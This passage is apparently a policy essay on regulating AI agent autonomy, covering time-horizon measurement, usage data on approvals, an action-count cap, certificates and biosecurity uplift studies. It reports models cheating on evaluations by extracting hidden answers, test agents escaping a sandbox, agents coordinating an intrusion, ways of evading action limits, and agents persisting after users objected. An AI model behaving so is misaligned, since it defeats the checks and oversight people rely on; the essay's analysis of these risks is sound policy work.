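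The error bars are very wide. Cotra gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because METR had few tasks hard enough to challenge it. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face intrusion, was harder still to measure because it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. When METR tested it in June, the result depended on how the testers scored the cheating:

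| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a law had set a trigger at 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen below it by the standard method and above it by the other two. The standard method also gives a lower score to a model that cheats more, so a less trustworthy model can look less capable of working alone.

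Other checks find that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also estimates that the choice of tasks alone often introduces uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction. Forecasters can tolerate errors of this size, but they are a problem for a legal threshold because it applies to individual models.

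Multiplying the horizon by a given factor does not always reflect the same gain in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a law multiplied its threshold by the same factor each year, the ability needed to reach it would rise by uneven amounts.

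The tasks also may not resemble real work. Most have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In November METR added more open-ended work, such as designing new tests for AI models. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year earlier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at an 80 percent success rate, horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own internal work. That ratio is rough because it relies on Naam's conversion from another index of AI ability. The gap between benchmarks and real work is only limited reassurance about safety, because breaking into a computer system also has an easily checked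 result.

A regulator could still use time horizons before a model is released. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks and requires only access to the model and enough computing budget for it to perform at its best. Because the error bars are so wide, a regulator could reasonably use a horizon to choose which models to examine more closely, but not to decide which ones a developer may release.

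### How long agents run in use

Anthropic's study is the most detailed public evidence on observed autonomy. It draws on full Claude Code sessions and about a million individual tool calls made by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median turn in Claude Code stayed near 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits and product changes contributed to the growth along with capability. A regulator who watched only capability tests would have missed part of it.

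Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure exceeds 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. On the most complex tasks, the agent itself stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. The autonomy of a session therefore depends on the model, the user and the product, and can't be determined from the model alone.

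Anthropic had Claude estimate the risk and autonomy of the tool calls on scales from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Routine checks that computer systems were working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The small group with high scores on both included hidden code for stealing access keys, although Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest cases were security tests. These figures are evidence against using autonomy as a general guide to risk. They are weaker evidence about loss of control, because Claude rated each action separately and that danger may come from a sequence of actions.

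Another weakness of running time as a regulatory measure is that a faster model can take the same unsupervised actions in less time. Anthropic already sells a version of one model that produces output 2.5 times faster than usual. A limit in minutes would allow the faster version more actions for no safety reason, which is one argument for counting actions instead.

Outsiders would also struggle to check the figures. Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish only in its own product. It can't reliably connect the separate requests that a customer's agent sends, so it doesn't know how long those agents run. It estimates that 73 percent of tool calls had a person involved in some way, but the true share is probably lower, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes labeled tool calls as having human involvement when they had none.

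Before deployment, a developer could gather this data only in a limited trial. After deployment, a regulator can use it to check whether the approvals that a developer promised actually happen. Such checks are feasible on a large scale for a developer's own products. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

### Reading the code and testing with a user

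A regulator could assess an agent's permitted autonomy before release by reading its code. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose scoring the orchestration code, the software that connects a model to tools and controls when a person is involved. They score two attributes, impact and oversight, and demonstrate the method on applications built with AutoGen, a framework for making agents. In the 2025 version, they emphasise that inspecting the code without running the agent saves money and avoids the risk of testing a dangerous system.

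Code inspection would measure the coding agent's autonomy better than the three scales do. An inspector could find the approval prompt, see that the user can turn it off, and list the tools the agent can reach with the prompt on or off. A law could then classify the product by the most autonomous setting it offers. The method works best on a finished product, because a company that downloads a model or rents access to one can write its own orchestration code, which an inspector at the model's developer would not see.

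Feng and colleagues object that code cannot show how users and agents interact, such as whether an approval request gives the user enough information to judge it. Code shows what the developer intended the agent to be able to do, but the agent may be able to do more. For example, an inspector might have missed the flaw that let OpenAI's test agents out of their sandbox.

Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent with a user on standby. The evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it fails, the user gives approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level. Testing at every level takes five rounds, but an evaluator can save time by starting at the level the developer claims.

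This procedure could work before release, but it partly measures capability again. An agent may need help because its designer made it stop and ask, or because it is not good enough to finish alone. A weak agent that never asks for help would fail the early rounds and receive a low autonomy level, even if its owner planned to leave it running unattended. The test would be more useful to a regulator if it recorded requests for help separately from failures.

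### Whether autonomy is a single quantity

Long before the current AI agents, engineers who work on military and industrial machines raised a more basic objection, that a single level of autonomy hides how a machine and its operator divide the work. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department stop using levels of autonomy. A vehicle may steer itself while a person chooses its targets, and that division can change between phases of a mission. Assigning the whole vehicle one level also draws designers' attention to the machine instead of to how it and its operator work together. A single level would also fail to describe a coding agent that edits files freely but needs permission to release a new version to customers.

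Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues made a related criticism in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). The first myth they list is that autonomy has one dimension. They distinguish self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) from self-directedness (freedom from outside control). This is close to the distinction between autonomous capability and permitted autonomy.

In 2020 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman put automation and human control on separate axes, so that a system can score high on both. On a one-dimensional scale, more automation always means less human control. A digital camera, for example, sets its own focus and exposure, but the photographer decides what to shoot and when. Anthropic's experienced users are some evidence for Shneiderman's view, since they automate more approvals and also intervene more often.

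The objection is correct about autonomy, but a law may not need to describe autonomy fully. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who treat autonomy as only one of four dimensions, argue that without some gradation regulators would apply the same standards to very different agents, creating unnecessary barriers or dangerous gaps. A scale for this purpose only has to put systems in a roughly sensible order, so level 4 need not be twice as autonomous as level 2, and each step need not add the same risk.

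A single scale of autonomy is easy to defend when one agent is both more capable and less supervised than another. It fails when the more capable agent is also the more supervised, as with a highly capable agent that asks before every command and a mediocre one that runs all night unsupervised. Any single scale has to rank one of these above the other, and that ranking is a policy decision about which danger matters more, even if it looks like a measurement. A legislature can avoid the problem by setting two conditions, for example by covering systems that exceed a certain capability and can act without approval. A rough scale is also better suited to a trigger than to a cap, because an assessor's mistake does more harm under a cap.

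## How a limit on autonomous action would work

Osogami's proposed cap needs no scale of autonomy levels and no time horizon, because it counts what an agent does. Before release, the developer or the company deploying the agent would file three things with a regulator:

1. The action space, meaning every action the agent may take without asking anyone.
2. The autonomy limit, which is the largest number of actions the agent may take in a row before a person has to step in, with an explanation of how the company counts them.
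3. Safety evidence, such as test results and operating records, that shorter runs have been safe.

The regulator would then decide whether to allow the agent.

For the agent that cuts a company's computing costs, the action space might consist of reading bills, stopping idle machines, deleting old files and moving data between suppliers. The company might file a limit of 200 actions, along with records of earlier runs of up to 199. If the agent had not finished after 200 actions, it would have to consult a person and could continue only under careful supervision. Osogami would let the company leave out internal reasoning and count only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software or interactions with people. Limits would differ between types of agent, since one that controls physical equipment can do more direct damage than one that produces text.

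Every action on the list must be harmless on its own in normal circumstances, so launching a nuclear weapon could never be on it. If the action space is too open-ended for anyone to establish this, Osogami considers the agent unfit for deployment. A coding agent's list includes "run this program", and a program can do nearly anything a computer can do. Taken literally, the condition would therefore keep most coding agents off the market, whatever the limit on the number of actions. A regulator who wanted to allow them would need a weaker condition, such as restricting where the programs run.

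### Why the rule counts actions

Research on safe agents usually describes the world as a series of states. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and safety means staying out of the bad states. Some methods penalise an agent for making other states unreachable, or for reducing what it could achieve if someone gave it a different goal. These methods work in small simulated worlds that the software can observe completely. Osogami argues that they cannot work for global catastrophes, because nobody can list the states that lead to one and an agent on the internet observes only a tiny part of the world. Actions are easier to handle because the developer defines them in advance and the agent's software can record each one.

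A list of actions leaves out their context. The same 50 commands may be harmless on a test server and ruinous in a hospital. Osogami therefore requires a sequence to be safe from any starting state that would normally occur without the agent. He suggests this is less demanding than it sounds, because some systems, called ergodic, end up behaving the same way wherever they start. But he concedes that real environments are rarely ergodic. The comparison is least helpful for catastrophes, because an ergodic system eventually returns to all its earlier states, so nothing that happens in it is irreversible.

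### From T−1 actions to T

The central rule raises the limit inductively, one action at a time. If there is enough evidence that every sequence of T−1 actions carries very low risk, the regulator presumes that sequences of T actions carry low risk and allows them. The gap between "very low" and "low" is a safety margin. It also prevents the regulator from approving sequences of any length by induction alone, because T+1 actions become acceptable only after agents have operated at T for some time without trouble.

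Direct testing cannot provide this evidence. An agent that chooses among 20 actions at each step has about 10¹³ possible ten-step sequences, and 20 times as many eleven-step sequences. A million ten-step test runs, even if all were different, would cover about one in ten million of the possible ten-step sequences.

Testers do not need to try every sequence if their runs are a fair sample of what the agent will do in use. If they see no catastrophe in a million runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of catastrophe is about three in a million per run, because at any higher rate they would probably have seen at least one. But if people then ran the agent a billion times, this result would not rule out 3,000 catastrophes. Lowering the bound to one expected catastrophe in a billion runs would take about three billion test runs without a catastrophe. The true risk may be far below these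 bounds, but testers could not establish that from these runs.

Tests are also unlikely to cover a fair sample of the possible action sequences. A capable agent searches for the sequence that best achieves its goal, which may be one of the rare ones that the tests missed. Different models make different choices with the same access, as the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise showed. Thousands of safe runs by an older model are therefore weak evidence about its successor, even if both can take the same actions.

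### What the similarity argument assumes

A defender can reply that the rule never depended on exhaustive testing. Engineers do not test a bridge with every possible arrangement of traffic, because they know similar loads have similar effects. Osogami makes the same argument about sequences of actions and formally states its assumptions.

Suppose that each sequence *z* has an unknown danger score *g*(*z*), and that a sequence is acceptable if its score is zero or less. Suppose also that two sequences at a distance *d* from each other differ in score by at most *d*. Then if a sequence scores −1 or less, every sequence within a distance of 1 from it scores zero or less and is therefore acceptable. The mathematics is sound, but whether it applies to real agents depends on how regulators measure distance and how they establish that a sequence scores −1 or less.

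The simplest measure Osogami considers is the difference in length. On this measure, two sequences of equal length are at distance zero, so they must have the same danger score. Reading 200 bills would then be as dangerous as deleting 200 databases. This cannot be right, and it conflicts with Osogami's own view that the number of dangerous sequences grows with length, though not every longer sequence is more dangerous.

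A better measure would count how many actions someone has to add, remove or replace to turn one sequence into another. Any sequence of T actions is then one step away from its first T−1 actions, and the argument works again. The assumption becomes that no single additional action can raise the danger by much. The earlier lost-database example violates this assumption, because the second action adds nearly all the danger.

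Whether one more action adds little risk depends on how errors build up in long runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes five ways this can happen. In the simplest, which it calls repeated exposure, each action is one more opportunity for something to go wrong. If errors built up only this way, the similarity assumption would hold well. With a risk of 1 in 100,000 per action, the 1,001st action would add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the total. But an agent can also store a mistake and reuse it, drift from its original goal, make one error that causes several later ones, or do outside damage that restoring the system does not undo. In these cases, the risk of the next action depends on the earlier ones, and shorter runs without incident may not reveal it.

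The safety margin is even harder to establish. Osogami proposes relying on a period of use without symptoms of unacceptable behaviour. Such a record suggests that the tested sequences scored zero or less, but it cannot show that they scored −1, meaning very low risk. By his definition, a sequence has very low risk only if all its close neighbours are acceptable, so knowing that T−1 actions have very low risk already requires knowing that T actions are acceptable. Records of near misses, such as how often an agent was stopped from deleting live data, would be more useful. If near misses become more common as runs get longer, the margin is probably shrinking.

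How quickly the limit could rise also depends on the size of each step. Osogami's example for training compute raises the limit by a factor of ten, while his example for actions raises it by one. At one action per step, going from 1,000 to 10,000 would take 9,000 rounds of evidence, or more than 170 years at one round a week. Larger steps would be faster, but each would rely on more extrapolation from the evidence. Osogami accepts that the rule would slow the growth of autonomy and says this is intended.

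The inductive step is better understood as a precaution than as evidence of safety. It keeps agents close to the conditions in which people have experience with them, which is reasonable when nobody can calculate the risk. Many companies already do something similar by choice. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use and found that 68 percent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The companies deliberately gave up some capability to keep their agents reliable. The survey dates from 2025 and relies partly on the researchers' own networks, so it is weak evidence about today's most autonomous agents, but it shows that short limits are workable for much ordinary business software.

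### Counting the actions of several agents

When one agent passes its results to others that continue the work, counting each agent's actions separately understates what they do together. Osogami would record their joint behaviour as an action tree, in which each action branches from the one that led to it, or as an action graph if the branches rejoin. The same rule still applies, so a graph of N actions is acceptable if all graphs of N−1 actions carry very low risk. If there is a central controller, it can keep the count. Otherwise the agents have to report their actions to one another.

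Representing actions as graphs instead of simple sequences makes the shortage of evidence worse. Ten actions in order, with 20 choices for each, give about 10¹³ possible sequences. If each action after the first can follow from any one of the earlier ones, there are 362,880 ways to connect them, which gives about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ possible trees.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why a joint count is still necessary. Hugging Face recorded an average of roughly 25 actions per participating agent. The agents took many more actions elsewhere, but a limit of 100 actions per agent against any one outside company might have stopped very few of them. A limit of 100 on their joint actions would have been reached almost immediately, provided that the counter grouped them together. But the agents coordinated through their own message board, so a counter that followed only the connections OpenAI had designed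 would have counted them as hundreds of unrelated runs.

Osogami has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance. Suppose two organisations hold the only two copies of some scientific data. On the same day, each organisation's agent deletes its copy to save money because the other copy exists. The data is lost, although the agents never communicated and neither came near its limit. A regulator could detect such cases only by pooling the action records of unrelated organisations, and that pool would be a valuable target for attackers.

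### Ways around the limit

The easiest way to stay under a limit on the number of actions is to make each action do more. An agent can write a script of a thousand commands and run it as one action, so a limit of 200 actions permits 200,000 commands. This can happen without any intent to evade the limit, since programmers routinely write scripts to save effort. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

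Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer in its coding agent that treats a chain of joined commands as one action and judges what the whole chain would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer examines the script's contents. This is a sensible way to judge danger, but it shows how arbitrary a count of actions can be. A regulator could instead count effects, such as each file deleted or each outside computer contacted. Effects are harder to disguise, but installing ordinary software could then count as thousands of actions.

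Osogami expects companies to define actions sensibly because they want their agents to be useful. That incentive also favours counting more work as a single action, since an agent that does more per action is more useful under the same limit. The regulator would probably have to define what counts as one action, at least for common types of agent.

An agent can also get around the limit by handing its work to a fresh agent whose count starts at zero, as happened in the OpenAI tests. A user could do this by copying an agent's notes into a new session. When one of Anthropic's agents delegates a task to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from a user, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, and checks the second agent's actions again before it returns the results. A limit would need a similar rule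 that the second agent inherits only what is left of the first agent's allowance. This rule would be very difficult to enforce outside a single company's systems, and Reed and colleagues warn that agents may recruit untrustworthy agents from elsewhere.

Some agents would never enter the system. A chatbot that only replies has no autonomous actions to file, but a short program that carries out its answers can turn it into an agent. Whoever wrote that program has to do the filing, because the chatbot's developer may not know the program exists. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes a code inspection that a regulator could use to check such a program, but this works only if someone submits the code, and a person who runs a downloaded model at home with bad intentions will not submit it.

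To enforce the limit, Osogami suggests designing agents to track their own actions and shut down when they reach it. The developer could build the limit into the agent's objective, so that the agent aims either to finish within the limit or to switch itself off. But this gives the agent a reason to pack more into each action, and it works only if the objective turns out as the developer intended. A counter outside the agent that blocks action T+1 would be more reliable. The incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) also favour a hard stop. Among 42 failed interventions with less autonomous agents, 25 involved an agent that continued or escalated its mistaken actions after the user objected. In other cases, agents completed consequential actions faster than anyone could react.

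Osogami concedes that malicious users will find technical loopholes, and relies on legal penalties to deter them. Reed and colleagues explain that people's legal responsibility for what their human agents or machines do depends on what they could foresee and what precautions they took, and autonomous systems make harm difficult to foresee. A numerical limit would avoid this difficulty if exceeding it were itself an offence, because a court would need to know only how many actions the agent took. But the court would need records, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that only 20 percent of the developers it studied logged or audited their agents' actions. The law would therefore need to make such logs compulsory. It would also have to punish breaches that caused no harm, because a penalty after an irreversible catastrophe comes too late.

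### What a human checkpoint adds

Osogami argues that the reviewer at each checkpoint must establish that the next run will start from a safe state, because evidence about runs of 200 actions doesn't otherwise cover the next 200. If the reviewer clicks "continue" without looking, five runs of 200 actions become a single run of 1,000, and nobody has filed evidence about a run that long.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent in August. Most of the requests are for safe, routine commands, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studies how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approvals may come from fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.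 Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 of them, and the request was too uninformative to judge in 31.

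Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the normal permission requests. 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the reviewer still let 11 percent through.

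These figures probably understate what careful reviewers can do. Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated reviewer, and the testers were not protecting their own work. People did much better in a less formal test, an online game about approving agents' commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players, who chose to play and presumably expected threats, caught about two thirds of them over 40,000 plays. The comparison is loose because the commands and the people differed, but it suggests that lack of attention limits human review more than lack of ability.

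A checkpoint after 200 actions would be more like reviewing finished work than approving a single command. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested this kind of review with 36 people who used an agent to write short programs. Some programs contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants had been told that passing the checks did not guarantee a correct program, yet they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79 percent of the failures, they were highly confident that their program was correct.

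Beginners fixed about 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed. A visible failure made them more alert, but only briefly. They caught half of the silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. This last comparison involves very few people, but it is a bad sign for checkpoints on agents that rarely fail, because reviewers will usually have just seen a series of successes.

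Whether human review makes the final result safer is less certain. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harmful actions that the user had not asked for in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated reviewer. The two groups were not random, because users choose the mode and may choose differently for risky work. An AI model also graded the harm. Feng and colleagues add that people can introduce errors when the material is too complex for them to follow. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a simulation in which sending a reviewer more requests made the system less safe beyond a certain point, although this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire.

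A lower limit is therefore not always safer. Reviewers approve by habit if agents stop every ten actions, but have far more to understand at each stop if agents stop every thousand. How much review an agent needs also varies in ways that are hard to predict. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent.

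The content of a checkpoint seems to matter more than its frequency. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. This may be partly because plans are more often a matter of taste, but users evidently read them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review among the alternatives to simple approval, along with flagging irreversible actions and letting people change a proposed action before it runs. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and forbidding some entirely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, so a reviewer should see what the agent has changed before reading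 its recommendation to continue.

Most of these improvements tie the checkpoint to a kind of action, such as deleting data or contacting a new outside system, rather than to the number of actions. A count is still a useful backstop, because someone then has to review the whole run even if no single action seemed risky. The reviewer should preferably not be the user, who wants to get the work done and so has an incentive to click "continue".

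A law would also have to specify whether an automated reviewer can serve as a checkpoint. Osogami's rule requires a person. If Anthropic's figures also apply elsewhere, requiring a person for every check could make agents less safe. But in an earlier test, Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic says that automated review should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In its own design, the agent has to stop and ask a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. A cap could use the same arrangement, with automated checks throughout and a trained reviewer at the limit.

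### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose a softer measure, the autonomy certificate. It would state the highest of their five autonomy levels at which a particular agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. A government body, nonprofit or company could issue it. A developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests before granting the certificate or asking for changes.

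The certificate would depend on tests of how the agent involves its user, not on a count of actions, so an agent could not satisfy it by packing a thousand commands into one. The tests also avoid the inductive step, because they make no prediction about catastrophe. That makes the certificate's claim easier to verify but less informative. An agent certified at level 4, with the user as approver, could still do serious damage if the user approved its requests without reading them. Feng and colleagues ask how to detect a misaligned agent that gradually persuades an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

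Certificates could help where one company's agents meet another's. The certificate would be part of the agent's data, so a bank's software could refuse to deal with an agent that had none, or with one certified to act without its user. This would give companies some control over which agents their systems work with, though it would not solve the problem of accidental cooperation.

The main practical difficulty is keeping certificates current. An agent given a new tool or environment may ask for help at different points, which would invalidate its certificate until the developer renewed it. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor updates, but developers now replace models every few months and users add tools themselves, so the issuer would constantly have to decide which changes were minor. Some mistakes are tolerable if the certificate is voluntary, since its purpose is to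 inform other developers and auditors. If a law made the certificate a condition of release, each mistake would either block a harmless product or allow the release of an agent that no longer behaved as it did in the tests.

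## Catastrophic misuse of tools with little autonomy

Every limit on autonomy returns control to a person at some point, which doesn't improve safety if that person is trying to cause the catastrophe. In the kind of misuse that biosecurity researchers worry about most, the person keeps control throughout. A chatbot or design program supplies only knowledge or a design, while the person chooses the goal, decides what to do with the answer and carries out each physical step.

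A limit on autonomous action would never apply to such a tool, because the tool takes no actions on its own. A regulator also could not make it safer by lowering its autonomy, since it already has almost none.

The danger of a tool with little autonomy depends on its uplift, meaning how much it improves a person's ability to do something dangerous compared with other available help. A chatbot that repeats what a textbook explains equally well provides no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Uplift matters little unless it helps with the step where the person would otherwise fail. For example, someone who cannot keep cells alive in a dish gains nothing from a better explanation of the theory. Studies of how well AI designs molecules, how well it answers questions and how well it helps people in a laboratory therefore support quite different conclusions about catastrophic risk.

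### Designing molecules and proteins

The best-known early warning came in 2022, when researchers at a drug-discovery company took a model that proposed new medicines and made it look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It proposed some 40,000 in six hours. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a Japanese article on AI and biological weapons, still gives this result as a leading example in 2026. Nobody would call the program an agent, since people chose its goal, started it and read the list. A rule on autonomy would not have restricted it, and the model was far too small to reach any of the compute thresholds in current law.

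The experiment shows that a small team can quickly redirect a design tool from a helpful purpose to a harmful one. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the researchers made none of the molecules and only predicted their toxicity. Many poisons are also already known. The difficult parts are making a chemical in quantity, handling it safely and delivering it to many people, and a list of candidates helps with none of them. The list would mainly help an attacker find substances that the authorities are not yet watching for.

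A later study, published in *Science* in 2025 by a team led by Microsoft, examined this kind of evasion directly in proteins. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with databases of dangerous sequences. This screening is one of the few chances to stop an attacker before any laboratory work begins. The team used AI to redesign toxic proteins so that their sequences changed while their predicted structure stayed similar. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a secondary summary, reports that the redesigned toxins evaded 75 to 77 percent of commercial screening. That range is only a rough indication, since results differed between screening programs. Detection improved considerably after the makers updated their programs, though some designs still got through.

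Here the tool removes an obstacle someone else put up, rather than making the attacker more skilled, and it does so equally well for a user who approves every step. But the test took place on computers, and a redesigned protein may not work. Toxins also don't spread from person to person. An attack with one could conceivably exceed the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's definition, but it could hardly approach the global catastrophe Osogami has in mind. The study is better evidence that a particular safeguard needed repair than that AI design tools make mass death likely.

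### Answering expert questions

A contagious virus is the more serious worry, and the most striking results about viruses come from question-and-answer tests. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical troubleshooting questions like those a working virologist might put to a colleague. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, did better than 94 percent of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities. The result challenged a common assumption that chatbots have textbook knowledge but lack practical laboratory knowledge.

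A model that can answer such questions is dangerous in a novice's hands only if the novice can get the answers out of it and recognise the good ones. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology. Some had only the internet, while others also had several leading models from mid-2025. They worked on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, spending up to 13 hours on the longest.

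Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues report 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7 percent, novices without it scored 5.1 percent, and experts scored 22.2 percent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible.

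The comparison with experts makes the novices look somewhat better than they are. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and only ten novices, from non-scientific backgrounds, took these tests. The scores are also low in absolute terms. Novices with AI still got nearly three quarters of the virology questions wrong, often without knowing it, since answers that participants gave with complete confidence were correct only about 45 percent of the time. Confident mistakes matter more in a project where many steps each have to work than in an exam, because a single one can waste months.

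AI showed no benefit on one of the eight problem sets, a long virology design exercise. The group without AI scored 58.2 percent and the group with it scored 53.4 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the models' advantage, which would mean that much of their uplift elsewhere came from finding the right literature. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because part of the instructions was mistakenly left out and some models refused to help.

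Two other findings are more worrying. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, so people may gain more as they learn to use the models better. And 89.6 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, the refusals and filters meant to block dangerous help. Developers have strengthened their safeguards since that 2025 test, but the result shows that a rule requiring safeguards can achieve little.

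Planning trials come a little closer to a real attempt. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released in November by the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon. Some had help from Beam, the company's new model, and others from an existing model, Kimi K3. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a successful plan would need. Reflection does not consider the results statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Because both groups used an AI model, the trial measures how much Beam adds to the danger beyond an existing model and cannot detect the uplift that both provide.

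### Working in a laboratory

For years, the main reason for calm about this risk was that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire at the bench and not from text. The hands-on studies published before 2026 had ten participants or fewer, too few to test this usefully. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that laboratories use routinely. Half of them, chosen at random, had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

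The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people using AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

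Some of the secondary results favour AI. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A statistical model that pools all the tasks estimates that the AI group was 1.32 times as likely as the internet group to complete the core sequence, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.69 to 2.35, so the trial is compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by about 30 percent, having no effect or doubling it.

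The result is imprecise partly because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions from 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Their forecasts came to 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. All of these people overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its failure to find a significant effect is far from proof that AI didn't help.

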